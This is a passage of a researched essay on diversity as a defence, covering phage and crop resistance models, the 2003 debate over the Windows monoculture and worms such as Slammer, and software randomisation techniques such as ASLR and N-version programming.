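The two combinations probably differed because A was easier to escape. Before the experiment, about 3.7 in a million phages in the stock could already infect A bacteria, and about 1.7 in a million could infect B. If those frequencies alone determined the outcome, the ratios would be about 1.5 for the combination with A and 3.2 for the one with B. Both ratios also fall within the intervals, so the experiment supports the ranking of the strategies much better than the exact factor of two. It also suggests that using the weaker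 defence alone is particularly unwise.

Phages that escaped both spacers were most common in mixed populations, although no bacterium there carried both spacers. This is hard to explain without the stepping-stone effect. Similarly, in experiments on broccoli, plants that produced two insect-killing toxins held back the diamondback moth well, but Gandon and colleagues note that this advantage may be lost if growers also plant varieties with only one of those toxins.

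The design of this comparison favours pyramiding. Both strategies use two kinds of defence, but every resistant host in the pyramid carries both, so twice as many defences are in use. The extra defences are little burden to bacteria, but they may matter a good deal to a plant breeder, who has to get several genes into one variety.

### Why some models favour mosaics

Other researchers have reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Djidjou-Demasse, Moury and Fabre (2017), in *Mosaics often outperform pyramids*, modelled plant viruses in a landscape of 400 fields over 10 to 40 years. In a mosaic, each field has one resistance gene, and the gene differs between fields. In their simple pyramid, every field is planted with one variety that carries all the genes. Across 45,360 combinations of conditions, the mosaic was clearly better in 48%, about equally good in 43%, and worse in 9%. When they optimised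 both strategies, including by leaving some fields susceptible, the mosaic still did at least as well in about 93%.

The most important difference from the phage model is the starting population. Djidjou-Demasse and colleagues assume an infinite number of viruses, so every possible mutant exists from the beginning, even if it is very rare. In one of their examples, where mutations reduce a virus's fitness only slightly, about 10% of the viruses in susceptible plants can already overcome at least one resistance gene. A pyramid works mainly by delaying adaptation until an unlikely double mutant appears. If that mutant already exists, there is no such delay, and a pyramid planted in every field is itself a monoculture through which the mutant can spread. They acknowledge that their model omits the time mutations take to occur, and that including it would favour pyramids. They also leave out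 recombination, the exchange of genes between viruses, which would probably count against pyramids.

The two groups also measure success differently. Gandon and colleagues look at the probability that a few phages will evolve and start an epidemic. Djidjou-Demasse and colleagues add up the damage to crops over decades, including the years after the virus has adapted. A mosaic still gives some protection in those years, because dilution slows a virus that can infect only one variety. Pyramids did better mainly where the viruses in wild plants, which start each year's infections, responded only slowly to what happened in the crops.

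A model that varied the mutation rate supports this explanation. In *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding*, Rimbaud, Papaïx and colleagues (2018) ran 180,000 simulations of rust fungi on cereals over 48 growing seasons, with a finite population and two resistance genes. When the chance of gaining an escape mutation was one in ten million, the fungus generally overcame a single gene within the 48 years but never overcame a pyramid. At one in ten thousand, a single gene lasted less than a year and the pyramid usually failed before the end. In an earlier study with the same kind of model, *Assessing the durability and efficiency of landscape-based strategies to deploy plant resistance*, the fungus established itself on a variety with one major gene in less than a year, but took 20.7 years on average to do so on a variety with two.

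Rimbaud and colleagues found pyramids the most durable option overall, but at the higher mutation rate, mosaics, mixtures and rotations could better delay a superpathogen, one that escapes both genes. All the strategies controlled disease equally well in the short term, and rotating the varieties worked best once the fungus had overcome both genes. Rimbaud and colleagues knew of only one experiment that directly compared several of these strategies, on root-knot nematodes in peppers. Pyramiding did best, followed by rotations and then mixtures.

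A mixture or mosaic can hold back a superpathogen because mutations it doesn't need on a given host still make it less infectious there. On hosts that carry only gene A, a superpathogen that escapes both A and B is less infectious than a specialist that escapes only A. Suppose half the hosts carry A, half carry B, and spores land at random. The specialist can infect only half the hosts, so the superpathogen spreads faster unless its extra mutation reduces its infectiousness by more than half. If 80% of spores instead land on the same type of host they came from, and the rest land at random, the specialist's spores land on a suitable host 90% of the time. The superpathogen then spreads faster only if the extra mutation reduces its infectiousness by less than 10%. Clustering the varieties thus makes ordinary epidemics easier to start but superpathogens harder to establish, which may be another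 reason why models that arrange the varieties differently disagree.

Parasites that reproduce sexually can combine escapes faster. If a strain that escapes A mates with one that escapes B, about a quarter of the offspring escape both. Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control*, added sexual reproduction to the landscape model and used values for grapevine downy mildew. Mating helped superpathogens establish in mosaics and mixtures, where both single-escape strains can be common at once, but it did not change which strategy was preferable under the conditions they tested. Combining escapes is presumably more important for human attackers, since anyone who has two exploits can put them in the same program.

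The better strategy depends on whether parasites that escape every defence exist or will soon arise. Pyramiding is much stronger when such parasites are absent at the start and rarely arise. If they already exist, or soon will, a mosaic limits how much of the population each specialist can reach, even after the first defences fail.

### Parasites that infect many hosts

A parasite facing several kinds of host may split into specialists or evolve into a generalist that can infect all of them. If a generalist spreads through the mixture, the hosts lose most of the protection that variety gave them, although the generalist may be a weaker parasite.

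*Host diversity slows bacteriophage adaptation* (2021) studied this process in a phage of the bacterium *E. coli*. According to *When is it better to be a jack of all trades*, an informal account of the same work, the researchers grew the phage with one strain it could already infect and others it could not. The phage could adapt to any of the new hosts, but it adapted more slowly when there were more of them. Phages from the more varied communities were also more likely to be generalists, which had lower fitness than the specialists. Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova (2025), in *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics*, point out that the researchers had chosen strains that the phage could infect after a single mutation. For strains that are harder to adapt to, the delay might be longer, or the phage might never adapt.

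Variation in the environment, rather than in the hosts supplied, can also favour generalist parasites. In *Spatial heterogeneity lowers rather than increases host–parasite specialization*, Hesse, Best and colleagues (2015) let bacteria and phages evolve in pairs of connected populations. The two populations received nutrient broth of the same strength in some pairs and of different strengths in others. The researchers expected phages to become more specialised where the strengths differed, but their measure of specialisation was less than half as high in those pairs as in the others.

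Hesse and colleagues explain this with a simple condition for a generalist to replace two specialists when there are no other costs:

βG > βS(1 + σ)/2

βG is the rate at which the generalist infects either host, and βS is the rate at which a specialist infects its own. The specialist infects the other host at σ times that rate. If the hosts are so different that σ is zero, a generalist can take over with just over half the specialist's infection rate. If specialists can infect each other's hosts fairly well, with σ at 0.4, the generalist needs more than 70% of it. Very different hosts are therefore good protection against the existing specialists, but they also make it easier for an inferior generalist to succeed, provided one can arise.

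Generalist parasites may not always be weaker than specialists. *A Phylogenetic Host‐Range Index Reveals Ecological Constraints in Phage Specialisation and Virulence* compared phages from Mauritius and Réunion, and found that on Mauritius those with a broader host range could also be better at suppressing their hosts. The comparison covers only two islands and one group of bacteria. *The host range of generalist and specialist phages in capsule-diverse Klebsiella hosts* reports an experiment with varied *Klebsiella* bacteria in which generalists dominated a community of twelve phages throughout, although several specialists persisted and two of them became more common.

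Even a generalist parasite can usually infect only hosts similar to those it evolved with. Jdeed and colleagues describe phages that evolved alongside one strain of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* until they could infect many of its resistant descendants. In tests, these phages infected none of 150 other strains of the same species.

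## The 2003 dispute over Windows and the arithmetic of a shared flaw

The farming argument reached a wide public in computing form on 24 September 2003, with the publication of *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). The paper warned that one attack could disable most of the world's computers because most ran Microsoft Windows, and it called for governments to intervene. Over the next seven years, critics raised most of the objections that any argument for variety has to answer. Neither side measured much, but simple arithmetic helps to sort the good arguments from the weak ones.

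### The case against Windows

Geer and colleagues cite the research firm IDC, which reported that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, and the web-statistics firm OneStat.com, which put Windows' worldwide share of operating systems above 97%.

They worried most about cascade failure, in which each machine an attack takes over goes on to attack others. In their view, an attack can threaten a whole society only by hitting something unique and indispensable, such as airport flight control, or by cascading. The owners of a unique target know what to protect and can pay experts to guard it, but a cascade spreads through ordinary homes and offices, where computers were becoming more powerful every year and the average user less knowledgeable about them. It spreads most easily between identical machines, because a worm then needs only one method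 of attack.

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means keeping spares. Geer and colleagues conclude that redundancy protects well against random faults but hardly at all against a cascade, because a worm that can take over one machine can also take over an identical spare, and only a different kind of machine can stop it.

Much of the report is about Microsoft's conduct. Geer and colleagues argue that the company tied Windows, Office and its web browser together through complicated, undocumented connections, so that customers could not replace one without losing the others. People who had to exchange Office files with coworkers had to buy Office too. This created lock-in, where customers stay because leaving costs too much.

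They also blame these connections for making the software complex. They start from estimates that Microsoft's operating systems contained four to six times as much code as competing ones, and apply a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. On that basis, they suggest assuming 15 to 35 times as many flaws. This range is extrapolated from code size, and they offer no count of actual flaws to support it.

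The argument about uniformity does not depend on lock-in, which may explain why a monoculture lasts, or on complexity, which may explain why its software has many flaws. A simple, well-made system that everyone chose freely would still expose everyone to any flaw it had. Geer accepted this, telling an interviewer, "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad" (Olavsrud, 2003, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*).

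The report's most direct remedy was a rule that no operating system could run on more than 50% of the machines in a critical industry or in government. Geer and colleagues also wanted governments to make Microsoft publish its interface specifications, help other suppliers develop replacements for its components, and agree future standards with the rest of the industry. They suggested making it offer Office and other major programs on rival systems, and letting users sue over security flaws that harmed them. They did not want to split Microsoft into an operating-system company and an applications company, because that would create two monopolies.

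The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had opposed Microsoft in the American antitrust case, published the report. Its introduction to the report accuses Microsoft of illegally shutting out competitors but says the authors reached their conclusions independently. Geer was chief technology officer of @stake, a security company that did business with Microsoft, and he lost that job the day after publication. EDRi, a European digital rights group, reported @stake's explanation that he had not obtained approval to release the report. Both companies denied that Microsoft had any part in his dismissal, according to eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*.

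The association's interests are a reason to read the passages on Microsoft's motives carefully, but they don't affect whether identical machines share flaws. Analysts with no obvious stake in the antitrust case also took the risk seriously. Within weeks, the research firm Gartner advised organisations to run some machines on other platforms, according to RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003).

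### The Slammer worm

One of the report's main examples of a cascade was Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft's database program SQL Server in January 2003. Every machine it took over became another attacker. Such worms can spread across the Internet in as little as ten minutes, according to measurements by Moore and others cited in *A Predator Prey Approach to Diversity Based Defenses in Heterogeneous Networks*, by Gorman, Kulkarni and colleagues. Nobody can write, test and install a patch in that time. Microsoft had published a patch six months before Slammer, but many owners had not installed it.

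Although the Slammer worm spread quickly, it affected less than 0.2% of the machines on the Internet, according to *Monoculture Debate*, a Princeton CITP blog post by the computer scientist Ed Felten. Those machines still sent enough traffic to disrupt the network for everyone else.

Slammer is therefore an awkward example for the report. Geer and colleagues explain its spread by saying that nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities, but this flaw was in a database program that few people ran. Code Red, another worm, also attacked a minority platform. *Diversity as defense* (Gorman, 2004), a message to a network operators' mailing list, put Microsoft's share of Internet servers at the time of that attack at 23 to 24%. A 50% limit on Windows would probably have left both worms with plenty of targets. A cascade needs enough vulnerable machines to sustain it, and a small fraction may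 be enough on a network where any machine can contact any other.

### Geer's calculation for a single firm

In 2005, Geer tried to put a number on the risk to one organisation. Let x be the chance that any one machine picks up an infection from outside during some period, and let y be the number of machines. Each machine escapes with probability 1 − x. If their risks are independent, all of them escape with probability (1 − x)^y, so the chance that at least one becomes infected is:

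1 − (1 − x)^y

Geer then asked how large x has to be for this chance to reach 50%. The answer is 1 − 0.5^(1/y). For 5,000 machines, x is about 0.00014, or 1 in 7,200, and for 100,000 machines it is about 1 in 144,000. If each of the 5,000 machines had a risk of 1 in 1,000, which would worry few individual users, the chance of at least one infection would be over 99%.

He also applied the result to web browsing. The web then had about 25 million sites. If about 3,400 of them were infected and each of the 5,000 employees visited one random site, the firm would have a roughly even chance of an infection.

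The formula has no term for diversity, so it gives the same answer for 5,000 Windows machines as for 5,000 machines with nothing in common, as long as x is the same. Geer accounts for uniformity only by first assuming that an infection will spread to all the machines once it is inside the firm. On that assumption, a 50% chance of one infection is also a 50% chance of losing every machine.

A second platform could reduce the expected loss if no infection could cross between platforms. Suppose the firm runs two platforms on 2,500 machines each, and x is still 1 in 7,200. The chance of at least one infection is still 50%, but each half now has only a 29% chance of infection, and the chance that both are infected is under 9%. The expected loss falls from 50% of the machines to 29%. As in a mixed field, the average falls because the infection has to spread from one machine to the next.

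Another estimate in the same article contains an arithmetic error. Geer calculated that attackers controlled perhaps 15% of all desktop computers, and remarked that this felt high. He assumed that attackers captured 30,000 more machines a day, that each stayed captured for 100 days before repair, and that there were 200 million PCs worldwide. That works out to 3 million captured machines, or 1.5%.

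### Where the 43% threshold came from

Geer also repeated a claim that the problem gets sharply worse once a single platform reaches 43% of a network. Gorman and colleagues had got that number from a simulation. They built a network of 12,000 points in which a few points had very many connections and most had only a few, a pattern researchers had found in the Internet. They picked 1% of the points at random as a vulnerable "species", released an attacker that could destroy only those, and counted how many points were left with no connections. They repeated this with 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%.

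The number of disconnected points rose in a straight line up to the 43% mark, then jumped almost vertically. Beyond that, more points were cut off than had a single connection left, and large parts of the network could no longer communicate. When the researchers made the best-connected points vulnerable first, the corresponding change came at about 17%.

Gorman and colleagues warn that these are not hard numbers on which to base decisions, and that results could vary widely with the shape of the network and the kind of attack. Another reason for caution is that an early version of the simulation put the collapse at a market share of 23 to 24%, until the team found a flaw in its code, according to Gorman's mailing-list message. The corrected result favoured antitrust action, but the earlier one would have implied that action against Microsoft could achieve little because, he wrote, nobody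 could enforce a rule limiting every supplier to 23% of a market.

The threshold is also a poor guide to the danger from Windows desktops. Points in the simulation pass on other points' traffic, as routers do, so destroying one can cut off its neighbours, whereas an ordinary office PC passes on no traffic for others. Gorman's group drew this distinction in a later report, summarised in Netcraft's *report microsoft not a threat to us national security*, and concluded that Windows could not cause a catastrophic failure of the network because it was not at the network's core. Netcraft gives Microsoft 97% of desktops but only 21% of web servers. Geer cited the same report for the 43% figure. Even at face value, the figure would not support the 2003 proposal, since a platform limited to 50% of a network would still be above the threshold.

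### One platform or four

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance in a given year of finding an exploit that disables every machine on a platform. If everyone uses the same platform, there is a 10% chance of losing every machine and a 90% chance of losing none, so the expected loss is 10% of the machines.

Now suppose that four platforms each have a quarter of the machines, and that each platform is broken with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The expected loss is still 10%, because each machine is as likely to fail as before. But the probability that all four fail together is only 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34, more than three times the 0.1 probability of any loss with a single platform.

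Failures on different platforms may not be independent, because the platforms can share code. The last column of the table shows the case where a flaw in a shared component disables all four platforms with probability 0.02. Separate flaws are slightly rarer in that column, so that each platform still fails with probability 0.1 overall.

| | One platform | Four independent platforms | Four platforms with a shared component |
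|---|---|---|---|
| **Expected loss** | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of losing anything** | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| **Chance of losing half or more** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| **Chance of losing everything** | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

The shared component causes only a fifth of each platform's failures, but it makes total failure about 200 times as likely as it would be with independent platforms. Almost all of the risk of total failure then comes from flaws in the shared component. If all the flaws were shared, the four platforms would always fail together.

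Whether four platforms are better than one therefore depends on which losses matter. A country that could cope with losing a quarter of its computers but not all of them gains a great deal from having four. An organisation that suffers equally from any break-in, because all its machines hold the same secret files, is more than three times as likely to suffer one with four platforms as with one. The expected loss fell in the two-platform firm, but it does not fall here, because the exploit reaches every machine on a platform directly, without needing to spread.

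### Objections about how far one flaw reaches

Geer debated Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former federal prosecutor, at the USENIX computing conference in Boston on 30 June 2004. Several of Charney's arguments concerned the claim that uniformity widens the damage from a single flaw.

He said that computers running Windows were already more varied than people thought. The security specialist Marcus Ranum had made the same point, listing differences in settings, patches, firewall rules and antivirus software. Bruce Schneier, a co-author of the 2003 report, later agreed. In *Software Monoculture* (December 2010), he observed that the Storm worm had affected only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, and attributed this to such differences and to network defences.

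Geer (2004), in *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?*, answered that a monoculture requires only that enough machines share a vulnerability, not that they be identical. Differences in settings do reduce a flaw's reach, so a flaw in Windows may not expose every copy. But an attack can be disruptive without reaching most machines. Slammer disrupted the Internet with less than 0.2% of all machines, and Storm later reached between 0.1% and 1% of its possible victims.

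Charney drew the opposite lesson from Slammer. If so few machines could do so much harm, he said, the world would have to diversify "not into two but into millions" of operating systems. His number is too high, since five hundred equally common platforms would be enough to reduce each one's share to 0.2%. But five hundred is no more practical than a million, and a few platforms would clearly have done little against an attack like Slammer.

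A reader of Felten's post extended the argument to three platforms, each with a third of the market. If breaking any one of them is enough to flood the network, attackers have three chances to succeed, and with the probabilities used above, the risk rises from 0.1 to 0.27. Someone replying on the same page accepted that modest diversity might increase the risk from floods of traffic, but expected it to reduce the harm from attacks that wipe disks. A worm that erases every Windows disk does not harm Linux disks, but a network full of junk traffic is useless to both systems. According to the notes of cdevers (2004), in *USENIX '04*, a questioner from Google said that Windows-based attacks had swamped the company's Unix servers and used up its bandwidth despite its mixture of systems.

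Charney also argued that monoculture is not really the problem when attackers want to steal or alter information. Spies want to stay unnoticed inside particular systems for as long as possible, so the number of other machines with the same flaw hardly matters to them. This is a fair limit on the argument, but the 2003 report was mostly about mass outbreaks. Perry Metzger, another of its authors, complained from the audience that Charney had not addressed those, and asked whether running only Windows made anyone safer from worms. Charney replied that old, unpatched versions were bad, and that customers should work out where diversity would help them most.

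Krazit reports in *Usenix* (2004) that about two-thirds of the audience favoured more diversity. Felten says that Charney gained some support during the debate but that Geer kept a clear majority. Felten voted for both men. He thought Geer was right about the danger and Charney was right that the critics had no convincing remedy.

### Objections about what attackers want and can do

In *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003), printed with a reply from Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft, Geer wrote that Microsoft's near-monopoly on the desktop drew nearly all the attacks. This is weak evidence that dominance attracts attackers, as is his later remark about botnets, because a platform with 97% of the machines would receive about 97% of the attacks even if attackers chose at random.

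Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, accepted that popularity attracts attackers and used this as an argument against diversity. Olavsrud quotes him as saying that any widely used system will interest virus writers, and that Macintosh users had plenty of viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. If he was right, a buyer who switched to a rare system might be safer because few people used it, but the system would lose some of that safety as more buyers switched.

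Web servers did not fit this pattern. The open-source server Apache ran about 67% of websites in early 2004, more than three times Microsoft's share, but Netcraft notes that worms aimed at it had never had as much impact as Code Red, Nimda or Slammer. Apache may have had fewer flaws that worms could exploit, or more attentive administrators. Worms also attacked less popular software, such as the security product targeted by the Witty worm in 2004, which only some computer users had installed. Geer himself cited Witty as an example of a skilful attack. Popularity is probably one of several things that attract attackers.

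Charney's main objection to a market split equally between Windows and Linux was that attackers would adapt to it. They could write one program that attacks both systems, or release two programs at the same time. Attackers were already combining exploits; the Nimda worm could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. A program that attacks both systems is like a phage with both escape mutations in the phage experiments, and the mixture does not slow it down.

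A month before the 2003 report, the programmer Crispin Cowan explained why deliberate attacks differ from accidents. In *Heterogeneity as a form of obscurity, and its usefulness*, a message to a security mailing list, Cowan (2003) wrote that variety helps against random, independent faults, but that an intelligent adversary can defeat two different systems with about twice the effort needed for one. The defender's effort also roughly doubles. The small probabilities of accidental failure multiply, which gives 0.0001 for the four platforms, but a determined attacker's effort only adds up. If one exploit takes a team three months, four take about a year, after which every platform can fail on the same day.

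The effect of variety therefore depends on how much the attacker can spend. Geer argued that attacking a more diverse network would take far more skill, so there would be fewer attackers. He expected this to improve security against professionals as well, because they could hide among the constant amateur attacks. Variety could plausibly slow down an attacker who can barely manage one exploit, but it protects much less against a government that can pay for four. Nobody in the dispute measured how many attackers a second or third platform would deter.

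### Cost, configuration and the weakest machine

Aucsmith's main point in his reply to Geer was that organisations standardise because one kind of computer is cheaper to buy, run and maintain. He said a firm with its own applications would otherwise have to redevelop them for each platform, which also adds complexity. He added that airlines do not fly as many types of aircraft as possible to guard against a design defect. Charney made the same comparison in the debate, saying that Southwest Airlines flew only Boeing 737s and accepted that an order to ground the type would stop the whole company. According to Krazit, Geer answered that some owners will always fail to patch their computers, and that the infected machines will then attack everybody else. The airline comparison leaves out this danger to others, because an airline that standardises risks mainly its own business.

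Aucsmith also pointed out that nearly all living things share basic chemistry, such as the Krebs cycle for releasing energy from food, because it works efficiently. Geer used the same cycle in the 2004 debate to argue that organisms protect the genes for such shared parts more strongly than any others. If he was right, a standard component may be acceptable when it is small and very well defended, but he thought Windows was neither.

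James Whittaker took a middle position. In *No clear answers on monoculture issues* (2003), he wrote that a single attack that could compromise every machine was obviously something to avoid, but that it was "naive" to treat monoculture as the main cause of the insecurity of the time and its destruction as the cure. His objection was about priorities, and he did not dispute how far a single attack could reach.

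The argument that uniformity can actually improve security came from a workshop for the US Air Force in October 2007. The Air Force planned to put almost exactly the same software on all its new desktop computers. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (a different person from Bruce Schneier) wrote up the conclusions in a report that Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reproduces. They distinguish three kinds of attack:

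- **Configuration attacks** exploit mistakes in how a user or administrator set up a machine.
- **Technology attacks** exploit programming or design errors in the software.
- **Trust attacks** exploit a system's assumptions about which other machines are trustworthy.

A monoculture helps against configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one set of safe settings and install it everywhere. If thousands of machines are all set up differently, at least one will almost certainly be misconfigured. This argument against diversity uses the same arithmetic as Geer's formula. Birman and Schneider also thought that diversity made trust attacks more dangerous, because one compromised machine could be used to compromise a whole group.

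They agreed with Geer that a monoculture is especially vulnerable to technology attacks, and expected attackers to turn to these once configuration attacks stopped working. They therefore recommended adopting the monoculture first, then using automatic tools to vary the low-level details of each copy. This order makes sense only if configuration attacks are more common than technology attacks. Workshop participants believed they were but saw no data, and suggested that the National Security Agency could check.

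Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, made the same case to general readers. They wrote that the conventional view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and based theirs on how attackers would react to each defence. Lala and Schneider (2009), in *IT Monoculture Security Risks and Defenses*, likewise presented automatically created diversity as a way to make it harder for one piece of malware to cause havoc.

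By 2010, Schneier had moved well away from the argument he had signed in the original paper. In an essay that year, he pointed to the variety that already existed among Windows machines and raised two further objections. He argued that a single system set up by experts is safer than two systems run by people who know each of them less well. He also wrote that "two is little better than one", and that a mixed network may even be worse, because an attacker can enter through its weakest component.

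The four-platform example supports part of this. If an attacker only needs to break into one platform, using two independent platforms instead of one raises the risk from 0.10 to 0.19. But it also cuts the chance of losing everything from 0.10 to 0.01. Schneier's objection is strongest for a single company, while the 2003 report was mainly about whole countries. As a reader commented under his essay, one farmer may grow only one or two varieties of potato while the region grows many. Similarly, each company could run one system well, and the country would still have variety if different companies chose different systems. This would avoid much of the burden of running mixed networks, but a flaw in one system would still expose the companies that use it.

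By the end of the decade, people on both sides could agree on a version of diversity that did not require reducing Microsoft's market share. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) had already mentioned proposals for different "strains" of a popular program, and at the USENIX debate Geer had suggested giving every machine its own instruction set. When Microsoft announced in 2006 that Windows Vista would randomise where programs sit in memory, Geer felt "total vindication", according to *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (Naraine, 2006). The report that cost him his job had instead recommended competing products with published interfaces, and no operating system on more than half the machines.

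## Making software differ on purpose

Software makers can create variety without making anyone switch operating systems. One method is to randomise the internal details of each copy of a program, as Microsoft began doing in Windows Vista by loading programs at random locations in memory. Another is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program independently. Randomised copies take little extra work to produce and stop many attacks that rely on exact internal details, but they all keep the original program's flaws. Independently written versions can have different flaws, but experiments since the 1980s have found that programmers working separately often make the same mistakes.

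### Randomising copies of one program

Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, argued that computers are far more alike than they need to be. A programming language fixes what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as how data is arranged in memory. Compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions, usually settle these details the same way every time. Forrest and her co-authors proposed choosing them at random for each copy of a program, because many exploits depend on these details and well-behaved programs don't.

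They also expected that if attackers had to tailor every intrusion to a particular machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort, and those sites could afford stronger protection.

Their first test was against the buffer overflow, an attack in which a program copies an input into too small a space and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. To take control, the attacker has to know how far that space is from the data they want to overwrite. The researchers changed a compiler so that it added between 8 and 64 bytes of padding, in steps of 8, to each larger block of temporary memory. This stopped an existing attack on a Linux printing program, with a negligible loss of speed. But each block had only eight possible amounts of padding, so an attacker who knew about the defence and could keep trying would probably have succeeded before long.

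The version in wide use today, address-space layout randomisation (ASLR), moves much larger pieces of memory. Each time a program starts, the operating system picks random positions for its code, its working memory and the libraries it shares with other programs. Many exploits reuse instructions already in memory, and *Oreo* (2024) explains that ASLR makes these hard to locate. An attacker who guesses the wrong location usually crashes the program.

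### How many guesses an attacker needs

Engineers measure the strength of ASLR in bits, where n bits mean 2^n possible positions. In 2004, a common Linux version had only 16 bits for libraries on 32-bit computers, or 65,536 positions. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, showed that an attacker could keep guessing until one guess worked. Their attack on a test web server with a known type of flaw succeeded after 216 seconds on average.

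Choosing a new layout after every wrong guess only doubles the attacker's average work, the same as adding one bit of randomness. If there are 65,536 possible layouts and the layout stays the same, each wrong guess rules one out, and the attacker needs about 32,768 guesses on average. If the layout changes every time, each guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right, and the average rises to 65,536.

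Shacham and colleagues concluded that on 32-bit machines, this kind of ASLR did little more than slow worms slightly. Watching for repeated crashes was not an easy solution either, because an owner who responded by taking the server offline would cause an outage. The researchers thought the most promising remedy was moving to 64-bit computers, which have far more addresses to choose from.

Linux now uses 28 random bits to place libraries in memory, and an attacker needs over 134 million attempts on average to guess the location, according to *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025). That is 4,096 times as many as with 16 bits. At the speed of the 2004 attack, guessing would take about ten days, with the program crashing continuously.

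The number of bits also determines how many machines a single exploit can take over. Suppose a worm tries one guess on each of a million vulnerable machines. Without randomisation, it could take over all of them. With 16 bits it would take over about 15, and with 28 bits probably none. But the worm could then start guessing from those 15 machines too, so a small number of bits may only delay an epidemic.

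### Why a leaked address is enough

Basic ASLR moves every part of a library by the same distance. Two functions that are normally 6,000 bytes apart stay 6,000 bytes apart, so an attacker who learns the address of one can work out the other. Larsen, Homescu and colleagues (2014) point out in *SoK* that one leaked code address can reveal the layout of the entire library. The attacker then no longer has to guess, so it makes no difference whether the address had 16 bits of randomness or 28.

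This weakness can affect a whole population because every copy may contain the flaw that leaks the address. An exploit that reads each computer's layout before using it can work on all of them, even though the layouts differ. Phages with an anti-CRISPR gene overcame varied bacteria in a similar way, by disabling a part that the bacteria all shared.

Moving smaller pieces of code separately forces the attacker to learn more addresses. Even so, Larsen and colleagues describe one attack that reads a program's code while it runs and adapts to what it finds. Another attack works out a web server's layout by observing which guesses crash it. Some leaks come from the processor rather than the program, and *Oreo* proposes a way to protect ASLR from them. *Comprehensive Kernel Safety in the Spectre Era* (2024) uses a formal model to examine the same problem for the kernel, the core of the operating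 system.

### Other ways to vary each copy

Larsen and colleagues surveyed about two decades of techniques for making software differ. Some replace instructions with equivalent ones, reorder them, or insert instructions that do nothing. Others rearrange functions or data, or reassign the numbers programs use to request operating system services. The changes can happen when the developer compiles the program, when the user installs it, each time it starts, or while it runs.

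Methods applied before distribution most commonly slowed programs by 1 to 11%, while slowdowns from methods applied on the user's computer ranged from about 1% to 250%. The survey cites an estimate that wide adoption requires a slowdown of less than 5 to 10%. This helps explain why ASLR, which slowed one set of benchmark programs by about 2% on 64-bit machines, was the only randomising defence in wide use in 2014.

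Researchers had measured these drawbacks much more carefully than the benefits. In many papers they counted the possible variants, but two copies can differ in thousands of places and still be vulnerable to the same exploit. A better test is to count how many pieces of code an attacker could use stay in the same place across copies, and few researchers had done so. Larsen and colleagues also found little work on how much diversity increases an attacker's effort, which is its purpose.

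Automatic randomisation also cannot correct mistakes in a program's logic, because it must preserve what the program does. If a banking program lets customers see each other's accounts because it never checks who owns them, every randomised copy will do the same. Randomisation mainly protects against attacks that depend on how the machine carries out a program, most importantly those that exploit memory errors.

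Some newer software has lacked even basic protection such as ASLR. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) studied OSv, a unikernel, which is a small operating system built to run a single application in the cloud. OSv's memory addresses were mostly predictable, so separate instances had nearly identical layouts. The researchers randomised the positions of the application and its temporary memory, making layouts less predictable with little added complexity. ASLR can clearly still help where it is missing, but a less predictable layout does not show how many real attacks would fail.

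A more ambitious design doesn't require the layout to be secret. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues proposed running several variants of a program side by side on the same input and watching for differences in behaviour. Suppose one copy uses only the lower half of memory and another only the upper half. If an exploit contains a fixed address, that address can be valid in at most one copy, even if the attacker knows both layouts, so the other copy will probably crash and reveal the attack.

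Giving each computer its own layout corresponds to mixing in disease resistance. Running the variants together is closer to pyramiding, because an attacker has to defeat all of them at once with the same input. This protection is stronger, but it requires running every program at least twice and depends on which variants the designer chooses. Davis, Larsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* that an attacker could defeat some combinations of techniques even though each technique was sound on its own.

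### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming began in the 1970s as protection against mistakes rather than attacks. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, a majority will fail on about 3 inputs in a million. Engineers have used two-version systems where errors are dangerous. In the Airbus A310, the automatic control of the slats and flaps disconnected if its two programs disagreed. On Swedish railways, a disagreement turned the signals red.

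In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

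Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of them. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

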